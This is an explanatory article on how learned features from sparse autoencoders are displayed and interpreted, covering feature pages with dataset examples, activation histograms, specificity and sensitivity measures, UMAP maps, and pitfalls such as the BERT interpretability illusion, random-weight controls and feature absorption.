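# Visualising learned features in neural networks: dataset examples, token effects and UMAP maps

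## What is a feature dictionary, and what must a display of it show?

A feature dictionary is a large set of directions, often thousands or millions, that researchers extract from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or the word "the" in a mathematical text. A small helper network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns the directions. The resulting dictionary is a table of numbers without names, which people can study only through displays such as pages of example texts, lists of words that a feature makes more likely, and maps that place similar features close together. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) presents all of these displays for a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic, so it is the easiest place to see how they work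 and fit together.

### Tokens, activations and logits

A language model predicts how a text continues. It first splits the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word is usually several, while a single character from a non-Latin script may take two. The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), which a series of layers then rewrites. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs.

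In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, sets the negative entries to zero (in the simplest version) and compresses the result. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron.

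After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix called the unembedding. This produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which scores that token as the next one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

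### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting such a model one neuron at a time, by looking at the text on which each is active, often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, so knowing that it is active doesn't tell a reader which of these the model is processing. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Image networks have them too, including a well-known neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

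One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but most features are absent from most text, so they rarely interfere with each other. For example, few passages contain both Korean and Arabic, so a model loses little by using some of the same neurons for both.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without it, even allowing only one active neuron at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the right token with certainty in that context but must split its probability among three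 tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Ordinary training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two contexts. The team stopped trying to build models whose neurons each had a single meaning and looked for better units inside a model that was already trained.

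### The sparse autoencoder in two formulas

The units they settled on are features, and a feature can point in any direction in the space of activations. The first formula describes the activations at one token as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the vector of MLP activations at that token. Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector with as many entries as x and a length of one. The number fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on this token. It measures how strongly the feature is present and is never negative. The vector b is a baseline that stays the same for every token. The baseline plus the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, should be close to x.

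The second formula says how to find the activation of a feature:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

The autoencoder first subtracts b_d, the baseline written as b in the first formula. The encoder matrix Wₑ has one row for each feature, and multiplying row i by the remaining vector gives a score for how well the two match. The vector bₑ shifts each score by a learned amount. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, which lets a feature be exactly zero on a token, as most features are on most tokens. The subscript i picks out the entry for feature i.

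Each feature has two vectors: a row of the encoder, which determines when the feature is active, and a direction dᵢ, which determines what the feature adds when it is. The two can point in different directions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic who repeated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Example texts show when the encoder makes a feature active, while token lists and maps are computed from the feature's direction, so readers have to check whether they agree.

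The autoencoder is trained to rebuild each vector closely while keeping the sum of the feature activations as small as possible, which in practice means that few features are active at a time. It works from the language model's activations alone, so its training objective does not refer to meaning or to the model's predictions. Suppose a feature that is active on Arabic text also makes Arabic tokens more likely. Training did not force that match, so it is evidence that the model uses the feature.

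The feature dictionary is the full set of features learned in this way from one place in one model. The name comes from "dictionary learning", an older mathematical problem of the same form, and is slightly misleading because the entries have numbers but no definitions. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model is fundamentally composed of such features or whether they are a convenient description after the fact. The usefulness of SAEs is also in some doubt. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) cite four studies from 2025 in which SAEs did not always do better than simpler baselines, and they continue to build tools for interpreting neurons.

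### The model and the names of its features

The 2023 study used a single-layer transformer. Its MLP has 512 neurons, and the MLP's input and output vectors each have 128 entries. The model was trained on The Pile, a public collection of text weighted heavily towards scientific writing and code. The team learned dictionaries from the 512 neurons, ranging in size from 512 features to 131,072, or 256 times the number of neurons.

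A one-layer model generates poor text, but its simplicity makes a feature's effect on the output easier to study. The MLP's output passes through only the compression back to 128 numbers, a normalisation step and the unembedding, so a feature's effect on the logits is close to linear and can be calculated from the weights. This simplicity also makes it less certain that the results carry over to larger models, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge.

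Features in the study have names like A/1/2357. The letter identifies the model, which is one of two transformers, A and B, that differ only in their random starting point. The middle number identifies the dictionary. A/0 has 512 features, A/1 has 4,096, A/2 has 16,384, and so on up to A/5, which has 131,072. The last number identifies the feature, which in this case is active on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. A name such as A/neurons/32 refers to a neuron of the model itself, so readers can open a neuron and a feature in the same kind of display and compare them.

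Most of the detailed analysis concerns A/1. Of its 4,096 features, 168 were active on none of the 100 million tokens that the team checked, and another 292 on fewer than one in a million, which leaves 3,636 worth a reader's time. The dictionary doesn't capture everything in the layer, so some of what the layer does appears on no feature's page. When the team replaced the MLP's activations with the version rebuilt from A/1, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With A/5, it kept 94.5%. The team advises treating these percentages with considerable caution, because it expects a long tail of rare features behind the missing part.

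### From a list of numbers to something readable

A human reader would learn almost nothing from a printout of a feature's direction, even though the numbers describe the direction completely. For A/1/3450, which is active on Arabic script, the printout would be a list of 512 numbers, one for each neuron. The three largest in size are all negative, and 27 are at least 0.1 in size. No single neuron stands out as the Arabic one. The neuron whose activity follows the feature most closely is active on a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. In Nanda's replication, about 4% of features corresponded to a single neuron and another 4% to between two and ten, while the remaining 92% were spread over many.

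Researchers studying image networks had already addressed this problem by showing examples. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed which patterns from the training images activate a given part of a network. Looking at a neuron's nine strongest images was common practice by 2019, when the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* warned that those nine may reflect only one of several things the neuron responds to. In 2020 OpenAI's *Microscope* gave every neuron in eight or nine vision models (the announcement gives both figures) a public page with its own link, so that anyone could check a claim about a neuron in seconds. InfoQ (2020) lists strongly activating images among its displays, alongside synthetic ones. Nanda's Neuroscope (2022) applied the idea to language models. According to Garde, Kran and Barez (2023),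 in *DeepDecipher*, it covers 25 models and stores, for each neuron, the 20 passages of 1,024 tokens on which that neuron is most active. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* added explanations written by GPT-4 for every neuron in GPT-2. Neuroscope has not kept up with newer models, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, and much of the browsing has moved to Neuronpedia, a public platform that hosts SAE dictionaries from many research groups.

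Bricken and colleagues kept the page of examples and added to it. For a feature to be useful, they say, people must be able to describe when it is active and what it does to the rest of the model, and the two descriptions must agree. Their first published view, the feature page, puts the evidence for both on one screen and exists for every feature in 90 dictionaries. The page shows when the feature is active with text excerpts drawn from both weak and strong activations. It shows the feature's effects by listing the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, and by underlining the places in the excerpts where predictions get better or worse when the feature is set to zero.

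The page for A/1/2357 shows excerpts containing base64 strings. The tokens that the feature promotes are consistent with these excerpts, since fragments such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp" are plausible continuations of a base64 string. But the feature is inactive on some tokens in the middle of these strings, including single digits, and a reader cannot explain the gaps from this page alone because it has no information about other features.

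To understand why a feature is inactive on some tokens, a reader needs to know what else is active on the same text. The second view starts from one of 25 texts the team prepared and lists all the features active on each token. For example, feature A/1/2357 responds to base64 strings but has gaps, so it seems unreliable when viewed alone. On single digits inside these strings, another feature, A/1/2364, tends to be active instead. A third, A/1/1544, which none of the authors had expected to find, is active on base64 that decodes into readable text. The three features appear to respond to different parts of base64 text, which would explain the gaps in A/1/2357.

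A reader who has found one base64 feature would also want to know about similar ones. The smallest dictionary, A/0, has only one, A/0/45, which seems to be active on every token of a base64 string, but A/1 has three and A/2 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Looking through 4,096 pages for related features is impractical, so the third view is a map. It places the 4,096 features of A/1 and the 512 of A/0 in one plane using UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours close when it flattens a high-dimensional space. A reader can start at a broad feature from A/0 and look around it for narrower ones from A/1. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) presents the same kind of map for 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, coloured by groups that a language model named.

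## How are the text examples for a feature chosen and read?

Most of a feature page consists of dataset examples, which are real text excerpts that activate the feature. A common feature is active on tens of thousands of tokens in a large sample, but its page has room for only a few of them. The feature's apparent meaning therefore depends a good deal on which excerpts the page includes.

### From a corpus to a page of excerpts

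The procedure has six steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the language model and record the activations of the chosen layer. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens of the model's own training text. They took only 10 tokens from each context (the stretch of text that the model processes at one time), which keeps a single long document from filling a page.
2. Put each recorded vector through the SAE's encoder to get the activation of every feature on that token.
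3. For each feature, keep the tokens with the highest activations, often the top 20.
4. Divide the range between zero and the feature's maximum into equal bands, called activation intervals, and pick tokens at random from each. With 11 intervals and a maximum activation of 11, one interval would run from 0 to 1, the next from 1 to 2, and so on.
5. Cut a window of text around each chosen token. The 2023 pages show four tokens on either side, so an excerpt is nine tokens long.
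6. Shade every token in the window by the feature's activation on it, from white for zero to deep orange for the strongest.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) used nearly the same method for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model far larger than the one-layer transformer. They collected the examples with the strongest activations and random samples from evenly spaced "activation buckets". Their text came from two public collections, which contain none of the conversations used to train Claude as an assistant, so the pages may poorly represent features specific to such conversations.

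The chosen token is in the middle of its window. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so only that token and the text before it could have caused the activation. The four tokens after it show what the model should have predicted next.

A nine-token window is sometimes too short to show why a feature is active. For example, feature A/0/341 is active on the word "the" in mathematical writing, and the signs that a passage is mathematical may all lie outside the window. Neuroscope's passages of 1,024 tokens avoid this problem but take much longer to read.

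Gaps in the shading can also mislead a reader who forgets that one letter can take up several tokens. The Arabic letter ث, for example, takes up two, and the main Arabic-script feature is typically active only on the last token of such a letter. The shading on Arabic text can therefore look patchy even where the feature is working normally.

### The activation histogram and feature density

Excerpts show what kinds of text activate a feature but not how common each kind is. For that, a feature page has a histogram with activation on the horizontal axis and the number of tokens at each level on the vertical axis. It leaves out tokens on which the feature is inactive, because they would far outnumber the rest.

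Feature density is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. In the 2023 study, it is typically between one in a thousand and one in a million. Neuronpedia also shows this figure on its feature pages. One feature there, labelled as active on numerical intervals or measurements, has a density of 0.010%, or one token in 10,000.

Density shows how much evidence a feature's page is based on. In a sample of 100 million tokens, a feature with a density of one in a thousand is active on 100,000 tokens, while a feature with a density of one in a million is active on only 100.

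Very low densities are also a warning sign. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the densities of the features in one dictionary, A/16, they found two clusters, one around one in 100,000 and another around one in 10 million. Almost all the features in the denser cluster seemed to them to make sense, but almost none in the sparser one did. They think the sparser cluster is a by-product of training the autoencoder and does not reflect anything in the language model.

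### Why the strongest examples are not enough

The way examples are sampled can change how a reader interprets a feature. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens. The 100 tokens with the strongest activations are all part of DNA sequences, as are 3,960 (40%) of the other 9,900. A page with just the top 20 examples would show only DNA, and a reader would reasonably call this a DNA feature, even though DNA accounts for 4,060 of the 10,000 tokens, or 40.6%.

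Picking 20 tokens at random from the 10,000 would correct the proportion but usually miss the strong cases, with only an 18% chance of including any of the 100 strongest tokens. Those tokens are probably the clearest clue to what the feature is for. Sampling by interval gives the reader both the proportion and the strong cases. DNA fills the upper intervals and the lower ones are mixed, so the reader can see roughly where the simple description stops being accurate.

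Interval samples are also biased, because a band with 50 tokens gets as many excerpts as one with 5,000. In the invented case, most of the bands would contain only DNA, so the page would still make the feature look more specific to DNA than it is. Readers can correct for this with the histogram, which shows what share of the tokens falls in each band.

A reader can also weight each token by its activation, on the view that strong activations affect the model more. If the 100 strongest tokens average an activation of 9 and the other 9,900 average 1, the total is 900 + 9,900 = 10,800. DNA tokens contribute 900 + 3,960 = 4,860 of that, or 45%. This is only slightly more than the unweighted 40.6%, because there are so many weak tokens.

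Bricken and colleagues sampled across the whole range because they thought earlier work, including their own, had relied too heavily on top examples. Some later work still relies on them. *Towards Universality* (2024), which compares features across model designs, used a language model to rate each feature's complexity from ten top-activating sentences of 17 tokens each.

### Specificity and sensitivity in the Arabic-script feature

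A reader who has formed a hypothesis about a feature can be wrong in two ways. The feature may be active where the supposed concept is absent, or inactive where the concept is present. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. (In medicine, "specificity" means how often a test is negative in people without the disease. Almost any feature would score above 99% on that measure, because features are inactive on nearly all tokens.)

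To measure either one, researchers need a way of recognising the concept that does not depend on the feature. Arabic script makes this fairly easy, since its characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems. Bricken and colleagues gave each token a score:

score(s) = log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

Here s is a short string that ends at the token, P(s) is its probability in the data as a whole, and P(s | Arabic script) is its probability within Arabic-script text. A positive score means that the string is more probable in Arabic-script text than in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script). For a string made up entirely of Arabic characters, the numerator is 1, and Arabic is about 0.13% of the training tokens, so the ratio is about 770. For a string containing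 any other character, the team set the numerator to one in ten billion, which makes the score strongly negative.

By this score, Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which feature A/1/3450 is active, against 0.13% of tokens overall. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the overall share, so weak activations are still some evidence of Arabic script. These figures may be slightly too low, because the score counts punctuation inside an Arabic sentence as non-Arabic.

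Sensitivity is harder to judge from a feature page, since the excerpts come from places where the feature is active. It can be calculated from specificity, the density of the feature and the overall frequency of the concept:

sensitivity = specificity × density ÷ frequency of the concept

If the Arabic feature had a density of 0.10% (an invented figure), its sensitivity would be 0.81 × 0.10 ÷ 0.13, or about 62%.

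Bricken and colleagues measured the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic-script score, with negative scores set to zero. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in exact proportion. Missed Arabic tokens and activations on other text both lower the correlation, and large discrepancies lower it more than small ones.

The team found that other features account for some of the misses. In a random sample of text, A/1/3450 was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and A/1/3134 was active in exactly those places. A third feature, A/1/3399, is active on the first token of letters that the model splits in two. The dictionary therefore divides Arabic script among several features, as it does base64. The misses on "al-" may be an example of what Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues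 (2024) later called "feature absorption", in which a feature is inactive where it should be active because a narrower feature is active instead.

A low correlation can also come from a flawed score. The base64 feature A/1/2357 has a correlation of only 0.38, which the team attributes mostly to its base64 score also counting hexadecimal strings (numbers written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F). The dictionary has a separate feature for those strings. The DNA feature A/1/2937 has a correlation of 0.8 with a strict test for strings of A, T, C and G. In a grid of examples where the feature and the test disagreed, the feature was correct in all but two. For instance, it was active on the space in "TGG AGT", which the strict test rejected.

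*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by another research group, shows a similar pattern. Its histogram for one feature shows activity mostly on apostrophes, especially at high activations, but not on every apostrophe. The histogram counts individual tokens, so the method works only for features that are active on a small set of them. The Arabic, DNA and base64 features are also easy cases, which Bricken and colleagues say is why they chose them. Most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, can't be described by a simple formula, so someone has to read the examples and judge.

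### Scoring the examples by hand

Adam Jermyn, one of the study's authors, did this for a random set of features and neurons. The scoring was blinded, so he was not supposed to know which were features and which were neurons. For each one he formed an interpretation from the excerpts in all the intervals and from the list of tokens that it promotes. He then scored individual intervals against that interpretation, awarding:

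- up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the strongly active tokens fitted it
- up to 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it
- 1 if some promoted tokens did not fit but had clearly different effect sizes from those that did
- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation was.

The maximum is 14, not 15, because a list of promoted tokens that earns full marks has no misfits to separate.

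He scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, which the team describes as a confident, specific and consistent interpretation that also explained the promoted tokens. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about it. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, but called that threshold very subjective.

There was only one annotator, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed with him, and as an author he had a stake in the result. The blinding may also have been incomplete, because neurons tend to be active on more tokens than features are, and a practised reader might notice this from the shading. These problems can't easily explain a gap as large as 12 points, but they make the exact median of 12 less reliable. The sample is also small, with about two and a half scored intervals per feature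 or neuron, out of a possible 11.

The team also applied its rubric to features from a model whose weights it had randomly shuffled, which kept the weight values but removed the learned structure. Some of these features scored 0, as the median neuron had, and others scored above 0 but below the features of A/1. Many features of the shuffled model are active on a single token, such as "span" or "file", so their excerpts look perfectly consistent. They lost points because the tokens they promoted made no sense. Consistent excerpts can therefore reflect patterns in the text without showing that the model learned to use those patterns.

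In the real model, examples from the higher intervals fitted the interpretation better than those from the lower ones. The Arabic-script score had shown the same pattern, and here it held across a random set of features.

### Scoring by a language model, and the problem of weak activations

Eight months later the features were too numerous and too abstract for either a formula or a single reader. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, do the rating. They gave it a description of a feature and examples of text on which the feature was active, and it scored each example from 0 to 3:

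- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole context
- 1: the feature is only vaguely related to the context, or related to a part away from the highlighted text
- 2: the feature is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text near it
- 3: the feature cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

They did this for about 1,000 activations of each of four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. The model rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the descriptions, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. They checked some of the ratings by hand. They had picked these four features for their simple descriptions, but in a separate comparison they found that randomly selected features were also significantly more specific than neurons.

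Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the drop at weak activations:

- **Confidence.** The model may use the strength of a feature to represent how sure it is that the concept is present.
- **Related concepts.** The feature may be strongest on central cases and weaker on similar ones. The bridge feature is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transport feature on instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through.
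- **Interference.** Feature directions are not at exact right angles to each other, so the presence of one can produce a small activation of another.
- **An imperfect dictionary.** The autoencoder may not separate the features cleanly. Bricken and colleagues had made a similar suggestion, that a learned direction at a slight angle to the ideal one would behave inconsistently in the lower intervals.
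- **A wrong description.** The reader may have misunderstood the feature slightly, and the error is more visible at weak activations.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the ratings alone aren't enough to separate them. Many scores of 1 and 2 among the weak activations would suggest related concepts, while many scores of 0 would suggest interference or a poor dictionary. The 2023 study's second transformer, B, also has an Arabic-script feature, whose activations correlate at 0.91 with those of A/1/3450. B's feature is the more specific of the two at activations between 0 and 1. Arabic text is the same for both models, so at least part of the noise in A/1/3450 probably comes from that particular model or dictionary.

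Both teams worry little about weak activations, since strong ones have more effect on the model. In the one-layer transformer, this is because features affect the logits almost linearly. For larger models, Bricken and colleagues call the argument plausible but not conclusive. Templeton and colleagues add that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse.

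This argument applies to single tokens, but weak activations can still matter when added together. In the invented DNA example, the 9,900 weak tokens supply 92% of the total activation. A reader should therefore check the histogram weighted by activation before dismissing weak activations. For A/1/3450, the weighted histogram is reassuring because most of the total activation comes from Arabic script.

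Sensitivity, or how reliably a feature activates on text about its concept, remained hard to measure in the larger model. It requires an unbiased sample of such text, which Templeton and colleagues found difficult to produce. A feature may also be narrower than its examples suggest, and so be inactive on much of the text that seems to match its description. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence.

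*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) also starts from the text, using sentences written to fit the four levels of the 2024 rubric for a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". Both the average and the maximum activation rose with each level. A few sentences about coffee, or about one famous bridge, can show that a feature activates on some of the text it should, but they are too few to show how often it fails to activate.

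## When do a feature's strongest examples mislead?

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google found a neuron whose strongest examples suggested three unrelated interpretations. They were looking for neurons with clear meanings in BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once. BERT can represent a sentence as a single vector of 768 numbers, and the team treated each number in the last layer's vector as a neuron.

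Among questions from the website Quora, those that produced the highest values for the model's neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A reader who saw only one of these lists would probably have felt sure what the neuron was for.

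To find out how common this was, the team collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Two annotators read each list of ten sentences and recorded any pattern that at least three of the sentences shared. Some lists held the top ten sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons. Others held the top ten for one of 33 random directions in the same 768-dimensional space, and 29 lists held ten random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a list came from but not how the team had chosen its sentences.

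| Sentences in the list | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average size of a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 6.8 sentences |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 6.9 sentences |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 38% | 5.1 sentences |

The top sentences clearly have more in common than random ones do. But the top sentences for random directions were as coherent as those for neurons, and there is no reason to think that BERT uses a random direction for anything. A coherent top ten is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a direction. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

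### Why it happened, and how much of it applies to features

Bolukbasi and colleagues blame three things: narrow corpora, clusters of similar sentences, and the annotators themselves.

The four corpora occupy different regions of BERT's space, and a linear classifier could separate them by their vectors with high accuracy. The Quora questions furthest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region from the sentences from novels furthest along it, and the two groups may have nothing in common.

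This applies to SAE features as much as to neurons, because a feature page can only show text from the corpus used to build it. Bricken and colleagues used the model's own training text, but some later displays don't. OpenAI's 2024 viewer for SAE features, for example, shows text from The Pile instead. The Pile dates from 2020, so a feature for a later event or product would have no proper examples, and its page would show weaker matches instead.

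Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend looking at examples from several corpora. This works better for SAE features than it did for BERT's neurons, because an SAE feature can be inactive on an entire corpus, and the reader then knows to look elsewhere. Every BERT neuron has ten strongest examples in any corpus, even one with nothing relevant in it.

Clusters help explain why a direction's top sentences share a pattern. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to include near neighbours, which share a topic. That topic may not be what the direction represents. The team checked this explanation by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions that the annotators found meaningful (a score of 0.026,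 where 1 would be a perfect match) than for meaningless ones (0.010). The difference is statistically reliable, but both scores are so low that clusters probably explain only part of the effect.

Some of BERT's neurons did have a meaning that held across all four corpora. The team sorted the sentences of each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's value and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily through all five groups in all four corpora. If the corpora were independent, chance would produce this less than once in ten million pairs. The words were mostly very common, such as "can", "is" and "are", so a reader would not pick them out as the theme of a neuron's top ten sentences.

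Clusters should be less of a problem for SAE features. Training pushes each feature to be active on few tokens, and the page shades the tokens responsible. The BERT annotators had to guess which part of a sentence mattered. But a broad feature can still have a narrow cluster at the top of its range, as in the invented DNA example. Readers can check for this by looking at excerpts from every activation interval, which the 2023 pages already provide.

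Annotators' habits in reporting patterns matter just as much when they interpret features. One annotator recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions. For the random lists, 19 of the 58 individual judgements reported a pattern, so a person working alone found a pattern in ten unrelated sentences about a third of the time. Anyone who interprets many feature pages can measure this tendency by having a colleague mix in some pages of random excerpts without saying which they are.

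### Readable examples from models that have learned nothing

If arbitrary directions in BERT can have readable examples, an SAE might also produce a whole dictionary of readable features from a model that has learned nothing. The 2023 team's shuffled-weights control was evidence against this, but it used a one-layer model, and results from larger models are less reassuring.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

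- the ordinary trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn to match the average and spread of the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained vectors for individual tokens left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

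A language model described 100 random features from each SAE, based on each feature's examples. It was then scored on how well it could use each description to tell excerpts with the right tokens marked from excerpts with the wrong tokens marked. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped at most layers, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which fits the 2023 result.

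A random network can produce readable features because it treats each word consistently. The word "span" enters as the same vector every time, and the random layers transform it into something an SAE can learn to detect. Most words are absent from most sentences, so the text already has the sparse structure that an SAE is trained to find. In small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers preserve this structure and may even sharpen it, but they leave open which effect matters more in real transformers.

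Such features may each be active on a single word, like many in the shuffled 2023 model. To check, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from the early layers to the late ones. In the randomised models it tended to stay low, so most of the features were active on single words.

If every shaded token on a feature page is the same word, the page is weak evidence that the model learned anything. The evidence is much stronger if the shaded tokens are different words that share only a meaning. For example, the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on the same sentence in several languages, which would be very hard to get from random weights.

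Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs on trained models find anything of interest, but they don't claim that the SAEs find nothing. Their scores also ignore the promoted tokens, which had made it possible to identify the shuffled features in 2023. The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who studied transformers that play chess and found far more meaningful structure with SAEs in trained models than in random ones. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to any single symbol in the input, so random layers have much less to pass on.

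### Text that should activate a feature and doesn't

Random controls test whether the examples on a page mean anything, but they don't help measure a feature's sensitivity, because a reader could look at thousands of excerpts without seeing one where the feature should have fired and didn't.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for misses in bulk. They gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature is active and asked it to write ten new texts with the traits those excerpts share. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it is active. The language model never saw a description of the feature, so an overly broad description could not make the feature seem to miss text.

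They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Most of the features they tested scored well. But of 1,347 features that had done very well on an automated test of readability, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Eight were active on none, although for three of those the cause may be the new texts, which began immediately with the words meant to activate the feature.

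A low score could also mean that the language model had written poor imitations. To check this, people compared new texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of real examples, so the imitations were nearly as good.

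The 6% figure probably understates the problem, because Tian and colleagues first had to exclude most of the dictionary. They cut each excerpt to ten tokens on either side of the activating token and reran the model on the shortened text. They kept a feature only if at least 90% of its shortened excerpts still activated it, and in the million-feature dictionaries 79% of the features failed this test. So many features activate because of text further back than the excerpt shows. The 79% figure may not hold for the 2023 pages, which come from a different model, but their excerpts are even shorter, so there is good reason to open the full context before settling on an interpretation.

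*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains one way a feature can come to have gaps. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features from Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found one that seems to be active on words beginning with S. Its examples look right, and it is a good though imperfect detector of such words. But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Another feature, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, is active instead.

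The SAE's training objective produces this gap. Suppose the activations on the word "short" are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, s for "starts with S" and w for the word itself. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs both active at 1, so its feature activations sum to 2. If the "short" feature instead points along s + w, its direction is (s + w)/√2, because feature directions have a length of one, and an activation of √2 (about 1.41) rebuilds the same vector exactly. Training rewards a smaller sum, so it favours the second arrangement. The "starts with S" feature then has to be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain s twice.

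Chanin and colleagues saw this happen in a toy dataset with four known features. The SAE recovered each feature when all four occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged those two in this way and still recovered the other two.

The team also confirmed that the real model depends on the merged direction. The "short" feature's direction contains only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the main feature's does, but the "short" feature activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Setting the "short" feature to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the team removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero made no significant difference.

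To measure how often this happens, they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise a word's first letter. They counted a case of absorption when the classifier identified the letter correctly, all the features for that letter were inactive, and one other feature, pointing slightly in the letter's direction, had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other. They found such cases in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The count is conservative because it leaves out cases where absorption is spread across several features or where the letter's main feature is only weakly active.

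Both problems get worse as dictionaries grow. Absorption becomes more common, and features become less sensitive. In Tian and colleagues' tests, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million, and correcting for how common the features were did not change the trend. Image models may behave similarly. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with concepts that people had marked in images. They found that features from larger dictionaries can match those concepts less well when the researchers change one attribute at a time.

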